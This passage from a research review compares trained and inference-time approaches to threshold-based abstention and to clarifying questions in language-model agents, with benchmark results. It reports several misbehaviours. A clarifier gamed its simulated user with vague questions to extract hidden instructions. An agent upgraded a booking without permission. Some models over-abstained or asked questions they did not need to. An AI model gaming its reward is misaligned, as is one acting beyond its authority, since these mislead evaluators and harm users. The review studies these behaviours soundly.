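| Recalibrated filter | 46.5% | 41.0% | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned selector | 45.7% | 42.3% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

C's coverage also hardly varied among the thresholds it was trained on (0.60, 0.75 and 0.90), so unfamiliar thresholds were not the main reason for the lack of variation. C had learned roughly one level of caution, perhaps partly because the penalty for answering cancels out of the update whenever all the sampled replies are answers.

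This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Terven and colleagues halved the planned number of training questions to save time, so the policies saw a quarter as many questions as the selector. The policies still took longer to train, at about two hours per run on a single machine, compared with less than 40 minutes for the selector. The study also covers only one model, and three seeds give little information about how much training runs vary.

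An earlier round, with different questions and a different training recipe, compared a reward that penalises errors with one that scores errors and abstentions the same. Penalising errors raised Qwen3-14B's utility on TriviaQA by 0.167. This is much larger than any difference among the four later policies, so penalising errors at all may matter more than the details that varied among those policies. Still, the earlier policy did not demonstrably beat the recalibrated filter.

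### From TriviaQA to NQ-Open

On NQ-Open, every system scored lower than one that always abstains. The selector scored highest of these systems, and its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original score. But its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it released were right, and at 0.85, 66% were.

Moving the cut-off would not have helped much. If the operator had used the stricter cut-off of 0.85 while the payoffs stayed at 0.65, the selector would have answered 4.3% of the questions and got 66% of those right. Its utility would have been about 0.0005, which is practically no better than always abstaining.

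Some of the apparent failure comes from grading errors. The automatic grader accepted an answer only if it matched a reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 0.0180. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's utility to −0.0040, with a 95% interval of −0.0152 to 0.0064. The selector may therefore be no worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open, but this result does not show that it is better. The review covered a small, deliberately selected sample, and one person, who could see the reference answers, checked labels that ChatGPT had proposed.

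### Training a decision on two or four thresholds

After the prompt experiments, Moon tested three ways to apply the threshold, mainly in OLMo 3 7B. In the first, a trained decision, Moon finetuned the model on TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompt. The target was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. In the second, trained confidence, the model learned to state its recalibrated P(True), and a rule outside the model compared the stated value with the threshold. The third left the model unchanged and applied an external threshold to recalibrated P(True).

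The test set had 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The trained decision did not respond to the threshold in an orderly way:

| Coverage at a threshold of | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | 16.9% | 31.5% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Decision trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 63.8% | 27.2% | 18.9% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| External threshold | 67.8% | 36.4% | 26.6% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

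The model trained at two thresholds answered about half as many questions at 0.3 as at 0.5, when it should have answered more. Its coverage dropped sharply between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.75 it withheld about 95% of the correct answers whose recalibrated probability was above 0.75, and its score was indistinguishable from that of always abstaining. Moon suggests that the model had trouble interpolating between only two thresholds. At 0.9, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target, so the model learned little at that threshold except to abstain.

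With training at four thresholds, coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the share of questions with inconsistent decisions across thresholds dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. On the penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1 point, this model scored 0.048 at the unseen threshold of 0.6, compared with 0.079 for the external threshold and 0.015 for the model trained at two thresholds. At 0.75, the four-threshold model was again no better than always abstaining, while the external threshold scored 0.036.

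The four-threshold model also failed a test that Moon had set before the run. At an unseen threshold such as 0.6, the model's decisions should have agreed more closely with the external threshold set to 0.6 than with one set to 0.5 or 0.7. They did not at any of the four unseen thresholds. The test is demanding, since a model can give useful answers without matching the rule that produced its training labels. The comparison with the two-threshold model is also imperfect, because the four-threshold model had 50% more training examples and was run with only one seed.

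Both trained models depended on the exact wording of the prompt. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose from about 1% to 93–94% in the two-threshold model and from 6% to 93% in the four-threshold model. The untrained model's coverage also rose, from 38% to 97%, so finetuning had not removed this weakness. When the prompt stated penalties in points instead of a threshold, the two-threshold model answered 32–42% of the questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

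The two-threshold model apparently learned which questions are hard in general. Moon trained a control on labels derived from another model's confidence, and the control chose which questions to answer about as well as the two-threshold model did. A model that had learned its own weaknesses should have done better.

Qwen2.5-7B did better with the same procedure. It scored 0.088 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before training, and its own labels led to better choices than another model's. An external threshold recalibrated with the test questions' labels scored about 0.10. The trained decision came close without those labels, although this result comes from one seed and 500 questions.

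Training a model to state its confidence also worked on only one of the two models. Two of the three OLMo versions stated a confidence of 29% for almost every answer, so no answers passed a threshold of 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its stated confidence and scored 0.074 at that threshold.

### Training across the whole range

If four thresholds work better than two, a developer could train on nearly all possible thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, training Qwen3-4B and a larger Qwen3 model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They usually drew the threshold at random between 0 and 0.9, rounded to two decimal places, and otherwise set it to 0.

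An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, also used random thresholds, but the resulting model ignored them. He et al. reproduced the failure and traced it partly to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which hides the size of the penalty in most groups. They therefore dropped that step.

That creates a new problem, because a few examples with very high thresholds can then dominate training. To control this, they multiply all the rewards at a threshold *t* by the same factor:

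$$R = (1-t)^b \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{abstention.} \end{cases}$$

The factor is positive, so *b* does not change the best decision. With *b* = 0, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. With *b* = 1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.9 points. Training starts at *b* = 0, where the threshold strongly affects the updates, and moves gradually to *b* = 1, which is more stable.

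As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Several of the benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified and GPQA, were not in the training data. This is strong evidence that a single trained model can follow changing stakes, although the weak response of Mohamadi and colleagues' single model had seemed to suggest otherwise.

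The result may also help to explain policy C's behaviour. Terven and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation either, but they used the *b* = 1 reward throughout. Fixing *b* at 1, He and colleagues found, can make it harder for a model to learn to vary its behaviour with the threshold. Policy C was also trained on far fewer questions, so the reward may not be the main cause.

Although the model responds to the threshold, it does not always meet it. At a threshold of 0.9, its average accuracy was 81%, well short of the 90% that the user asked for. The test thresholds also lay within the range used in training, so this is a better test of new datasets than of new thresholds. He and colleagues compared their method only with other trained models, so the study does not show whether a good gate on the original model would have done as well.

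### Moving a calibrated threshold to new questions

An external threshold responds to the stakes in an orderly way by design, but its usefulness depends on the questions used to calibrate it. Moon measured this on the 12 checkpoints from the prompt experiments. At 0.5, the external threshold calibrated with labels from the test questions themselves outscored the prompt line that offers "I abstain" on all 12 checkpoints. It answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while models given the prompt line answered only 7%. Its score was 0.067 higher on the scale where a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.5. At 0.75, the difference was too small to tell which method was better.

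The gate performed badly when it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, but it did no harm when the datasets were swapped. When calibrated on TriviaQA with a threshold of 0.75, it released 29% of the answers on PopQA. The published figures imply that only about 52% of those were right, so the gate scored below both the prompt line and always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA, it was too cautious, releasing just 11% of the answers on TriviaQA, of which about 89% were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.104 higher than the prompt line.

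PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so an answer with the same P(True) score is less likely to be right there. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same asymmetry for a gate on language models that judge which of two replies is better. When the calibration questions were easier than the test questions, the error rate reached 20%, against a limit of 10%. When they were harder, it stayed between 3.5% and 6.7%. Calibration transferred successfully between benchmarks of similar difficulty.

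In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual texts also kept the error rate broadly near its target on another. But in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a gate calibrated on NQ-Open released no answers on TriviaQA. Adding labelled TriviaQA questions did not help, so the change of dataset may not have been the only problem.

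*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) also concludes that trained abstention is hard to transfer. The study finetuned models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about dates and periods, and they abstained correctly somewhat more often on other kinds of question. Mohamadi and colleagues report better transfer within medicine, where specialist models trained on one set of questions kept their trade-off between errors and abstentions on another.

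In one experiment, *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small probe on a frozen model to choose one of two answers or "cannot answer". On new datasets, the probe's score for "cannot answer" held up, but its answers and its built-in rule for choosing among the three options did not. Similarly, *SIEVES* (2026), which scores answers to questions about images, found that its scores transferred in many settings but that a fixed threshold did not reliably control the error rate.

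Neither training the decision into the model nor imposing it at inference time therefore ensures reliable performance on new questions. To correct poor performance, the operator of a gate can label some of the new questions and move the threshold, while a trained policy may need more training. The number of labels the gate needs depends on the aim. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's external threshold scored −0.042 on average with 100 labels and +0.023 with 200, compared with +0.036 with all 2,540. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% takes at least 29 released answers, even if all of them are right. With only 25, a gate with an error rate of exactly 10% would get all of them right about 7% of the time.

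## Studies of when to ask a clarifying question

The matched comparisons and transfer tests covered only answering and abstaining. To decide when to ask, a model must also judge whether information is missing, whether the user has it, and whether the reply is worth the extra turn. Suppose a customer wants an airline's assistant to move a booking to a later flight. Only the customer knows what "later" means, but the airline's records show which flights have seats. The assistant would waste a turn by asking the customer about seats, but could book the wrong flight if it only checked the records.

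Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, counted the kinds of uncertainty an agent faces in τ-bench, a benchmark where it handles retail and airline requests by talking to a simulated user and calling the company's tools. Of 19,022 decisions where something was uncertain, only 10.9% depended on the user's intentions or preferences. In the rest, the agent could in principle resolve the uncertainty from records, policies, calculations or the earlier conversation. In 645 cases, it asked the user for something it could have looked up.

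### Asking with unmodified models

Early designs relied on a single score. CLAM (2022) rated how ambiguous a question was and asked for clarification if the rating passed a threshold. In 2023, researchers used agreement among sampled answers to judge when a model should answer an ambiguous question. But disagreement, like low confidence, doesn't by itself show whether the user could help, because answers also vary when the model doesn't know.

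*MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) divides the decision of when to ask among several GPT-4o agents that make bookings for a simulated user. A supervisor receives each request and asks for any missing general details, such as the size of the group. If it has nothing to ask, it passes the request to a specialist for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis or attractions, which can ask about details such as the cuisine before booking. The prompts list the kinds of ambiguity that each agent should handle.

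They tested the system on 1,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ 2.4, a set of travel and booking conversations, and ran each version five times:

| Agents told to ask | Mean success | Best run | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 54.5% | 6.53 |
| Specialists | 54.9% | 55.6% | 5.53 |
| Supervisor | 55.5% | 57.1% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% | 62.3% | 4.86 |

The published gain of 7.8 points, from 54.5% to 62.3%, is the difference between the best runs, while the mean rose by 4.7 points. Conversations also became shorter, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to collecting the necessary details early and repeating less. A question can therefore save more turns than it adds. But the baseline is weak because it is the same agents without the instructions to ask.

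### Deciding when to stop asking

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested what a model does after its first clarifying question. For each of 1,020 ambiguous requests, they wrote replies from six types of simulated user. The model can then answer or ask again, but not abstain. It should answer if the user gives a precise reply or refuses to say more, and ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

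The paper concludes that models tend to answer too early, but its results show that some also keep asking when they should stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice after only 36.8% of precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after only 14.5% of refusals. In the other cases they asked again. A system that always asked again would score 66.7% on average, because that is the right choice for four of the six user types. The best of the ten models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 77.1%, and two scored below 66.7%.

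Their own system, ClarifyAgent, calls an unmodified model once for each of five steps:

1. Mark each relevant detail as filled, missing or contradictory.
2. Guess which of the six types the user belongs to.
3. Update a record of the unresolved details.
4. Decide whether to ask or answer.
5. Write the question or answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B, ClarifyAgent raised accuracy from 57.9% to 88.0%. The best other prompting method reached 66.4%, and a majority vote over five samples, which uses about as much computation, reached 62.9%. Removing the planner, which makes the decision in step 4, lowered accuracy to 83.0%, so most of the gain does not depend on a separate planning step.

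Guessing the user's type makes the test easier than it looks, because the correct action appears to follow directly from the type. A system that knows the six types and identifies the right one needs only a simple rule to choose the action. Without the guess, accuracy was still 81.5%, well above the other methods. An inference-time procedure can therefore greatly improve the choice between asking and answering, although this benchmark probably overstates how much it would help with real users.

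### Weighing a question against its cost

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance*, built a controller that, unlike ClarifyAgent, accounts for the user's time when deciding whether to ask a question. Their assistant helps people find usable food services and helps providers plan what to supply and where. Its agents use frozen models. They depend on one another's conclusions, so one uncertain fact, such as whether the user meets a service's requirements, can affect several agents.

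For each possible question *q*, the controller simulates replies and reruns the agents that the reply would affect. It then estimates how much the question would improve the completed plan, Δ*U*(*q*), and what the question and any follow-ups would cost, *C*(*q*). It selects

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \big[\Delta U(q) - C(q)\big]$$

and asks the question only if the difference is positive. This applies the expected value of asking from decision theory to a whole plan.

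The controller also considers asking the user to compromise. If no plan meets all of the user's preferences, it looks for the smallest change that would make one feasible and asks whether the user would accept it. The estimated cost includes the follow-up questions needed to make the compromise work.

Shi and colleagues prove that if every estimated net value is within ε of the true one, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best option considered, because the controller may overrate its choice by up to ε and underrate the best option by up to ε. The proof doesn't show that ε is small. Its size depends on how well the system predicts the user's replies and their consequences. Shi and colleagues report that the system outperformed the baselines they tested on three tasks: finding services, nutritional reasoning and choosing sites for food transfers.

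### Training an agent to ask

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, changed the weights of the agent itself, Qwen2.5-7B. They generated about 25,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ 2.4 in which the agent has to resolve an ambiguity to complete the task. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and its question between separate markers. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}},$$

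where the first term checks that the markers appear in the right order and the second is another model's score for the question's relevance, clarity and usefulness. Completing the booking earns nothing.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 25.6% | 8.12 |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.8% | 7.32 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 45.7% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.82 |

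DPO trains on pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one that succeeds after clarification and one that fails without it. Its result is indistinguishable from SpeakRL's, given the variation between runs. Supervised finetuning helped little, which suggests that training on examples of this kind of dialogue is not enough. Training on the contrast between asking and not asking may matter more than using reinforcement learning.

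The reward is better at training the model to ask questions than at training it not to ask needless ones. A reply with reasoning but no question may receive only partial credit for its format, and nothing rewards a correct decision not to ask. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize needless questions. The trained model's conversations became shorter, but the evaluation used the same split of MultiWOZ as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model would ask too much elsewhere.

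With prompting alone, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.1%, about two points below SpeakRL. Training therefore brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one that had no special training to ask. This supports the weak claim for training but not the strong one.

### Rewarding what the reply reveals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the main agent frozen and trained a clarifier, a Qwen3-1.7B model that can ask the user a question after the agent calls a tool. They scored each question by how much the reply helped identify the user's goal, rather than by the rating of a judge, who may prefer a well-written question that reveals nothing.

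Let *x* be the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the reply and *G* the user's true goal. The reward is

$$R = \ell(G \mid x, Q, A) - \ell(G \mid x),$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the clarifier gives to each token of the goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking which payment method to use reveals the card and raises ℓ from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange reveals nothing new and earns −0.05. Not asking earns 0.

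The clarifier therefore learns not to ask when a reply would probably not help. But the reward does not penalize questions for taking the user's time, and it gives credit for information about any part of the goal, even if that information would not change what the agent does next.

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Qwen3-8B as the main agent. Success is the average of the two domains:

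| Clarifier | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a judge's scores | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 18.1% | 3.9 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The number of questions clearly fell, but the difference in success between the prompted and trained versions is much less certain, because it amounts to about four of the 165 tasks.

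The gains are small because the agent was weak. Even when the user stated everything at the start (last row), it completed only 18% of the tasks, so missing information was not its main problem and better questions could not help much. The 18% is not a strict ceiling, since forcing a moderate number of questions raised success to over 21% in another experiment.

Deng and colleagues also tested the clarifier with four other agents. Across all five, the average success rate was 23.6% without clarification, 23.0% with a prompted Qwen3-8B clarifier and 27.0% with the trained one. (The paper gives the last figure as 27.3%, but the results for the five agents average 27.0%.) With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the prompted and trained clarifiers did about equally well, at 39.6% and 39.7%.

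### Asking the user or checking the records

Li and colleagues' system, PROUR, chooses among acting, asking the user and checking the company's records. It samples five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates a probability distribution over the agent's next action under each one. Let *p*ₖ be the distribution under interpretation *k*, *p̄* their average and *H* the entropy. PROUR calculates

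$$AU = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad EU = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

*AU* is high when different interpretations call for different actions, so the system should ask the user. *EU* is high when the next action remains uncertain even under a single interpretation, so the system should check the records.

Two simplified cases, each with two interpretations and two possible actions, show the difference:

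| | Total entropy | *AU* | *EU* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each interpretation points to a different action | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask the user |
| Both interpretations split evenly between the actions | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Check the records |

PROUR asks a clarifying question when *AU* exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it checks the records if *EU* exceeds 0.20 and acts if it does not. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using 240 labelled decisions and left the router's weights unchanged. Each routing decision takes 30 model calls.

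They trained only the component that writes the questions, another Qwen3-1.7B model. Its reward, which extends Deng and colleagues' method, measures progress towards identifying the user's goal when the component asks the user, and the next action in a reference solution when it checks the records. The component can also decide that no question is needed, so its training can affect when the system asks as well as what it asks.

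With the router, main agent and prompt templates held fixed, training raised success on τ-bench from 22.5% to 28.2%. The system scored 17.4% without any questions, so prompting alone accounted for nearly half of the total gain. Replacing the small generator with a prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 28.8%. Training improved success by 2.7 points on retail tasks and 8.7 on airline tasks, even though the training data covered only retail. The airline gain is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it amounts to about four of 50 tasks.

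Stronger agents gained less from the trained generator:

| Main agent | No questions | Prompted Qwen3-8B generator | Trained Qwen3-1.7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.4% | 24.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% |

For the two stronger agents, the version without trained weights achieved almost 90% of the improvement. The prompted generator is larger than the trained one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows how much routing and prompting can achieve without training.

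The router's thresholds need adjusting when the model changes. When Li and colleagues used GLM-4-32B as both agent and router, the success rate was 33.3% with the thresholds chosen for Qwen3-8B and 37.0% with thresholds chosen for GLM. An external rule for asking has the same weakness as a confidence gate, because its scores mean different things in different models.

### How far the comparisons isolate training

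Each study of training includes a comparison with the same starting model:

| | What training changed | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acikgoz and colleagues, *SpeakRL* | The whole 7B agent | 25.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | A 1.7B clarifier | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| Li and colleagues | A 1.7B question generator | 22.5% | 28.2% |

These comparisons are cleaner than PassiveQA's, where the finetuned planner received different inputs and still asked at the right time less reliably than random choice. Li and colleagues' comparison is the most controlled because it keeps the external router the same and changes only the generator's weights. In the other two, only a prompt guides the untrained model's decision. Deng and colleagues' prompted clarifier is an especially weak baseline because it did worse than having no clarifier.

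None of the three gives the small untrained model a stronger way to select questions, such as sampling several, estimating the value of each and asking only the best, as Shi and colleagues' controller does. The nearest test is Li and colleagues' reimplementation of SAGE-Agent, which asks the user the question with the highest estimated value. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 21.1% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for a version of PROUR that could ask the user but not check the records. The two systems differ in both training and how they detect uncertainty, so either or both could explain the gap.

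One result in the same study also favours inference-time control. PROUR with a prompted Qwen3-8B generator scored 24.1%, slightly above the 22.9% for Li and colleagues' reimplementation of the trained clarifier. Unlike the clarifier, PROUR could also consult the records. Where a system looks for information can therefore matter as much as whether its questions come from a model trained to ask them.

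The number of questions varies too. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task and the prompted one asked 4.2, while PROUR's generator asked 3.9 before training and 2.2 after. None of these studies had both versions ask equally often, which a fair test of question selection requires, just as a fair test of abstention requires matched coverage.

### Simulated users and constructed labels

All the conversations use simulated users, which can make asking look easier than it is. A simulated user usually has a fixed goal, knows the relevant details and doesn't leave after too many questions. Deng and colleagues found that their clarifier learned to exploit the simulated user. When the clarifier asked a vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, the standard τ-bench user revealed the next part of its instructions, and the clarifier soon asked almost only such questions.

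During training, they replaced it with a stricter user that revealed details only when asked specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues did the same. Both studies returned to a more cooperative user for the final tests, so a vague question could get a more useful reply in those tests than from an impatient customer.

The simulated user can also have the same tendencies as the system it is used to test. *MAC* uses GPT-4o for both the agents and the user. *SpeakRL* uses Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the training dialogues, simulate the user and, in the main setup, score the questions. A model trained to get high scores from Claude may therefore have an advantage when Claude also supplies the replies.

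Measuring task success avoids the need to label each decision as right or wrong, but success depends on both the quality of the questions and the agent's ability to use the answers. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the clarifier correctly established a customer's budget, but the agent had already upgraded the booking without permission.

Labels for individual decisions have their own problems. PassiveQA treated an invitation to continue a conversation as a need for clarification. ClarifyMT-Bench takes its labels from the process that generated the dialogues. Two people reviewed the quality of the opening requests and clarifying questions, but the review did not test whether people would agree on when to stop asking.

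The labels for PROUR's router also depend on a debatable rule, which counts a missing email address or order number as a fact to check even if the agent has to get it from the user. GPT-5.5 drafted the labels under this rule, and the researchers corrected them. They fitted the router's thresholds to labels of this kind but did not give the full rule to the prompted router they compared it with. On 240 airline decisions, the calibrated router had a macro F1 of 74.0% and the prompted one 54.2%. The gap was much smaller when success was measured on complete tasks, which were not scored against these labels. The calibrated router completed 28.2% of the tasks and the prompted one 25.8%.
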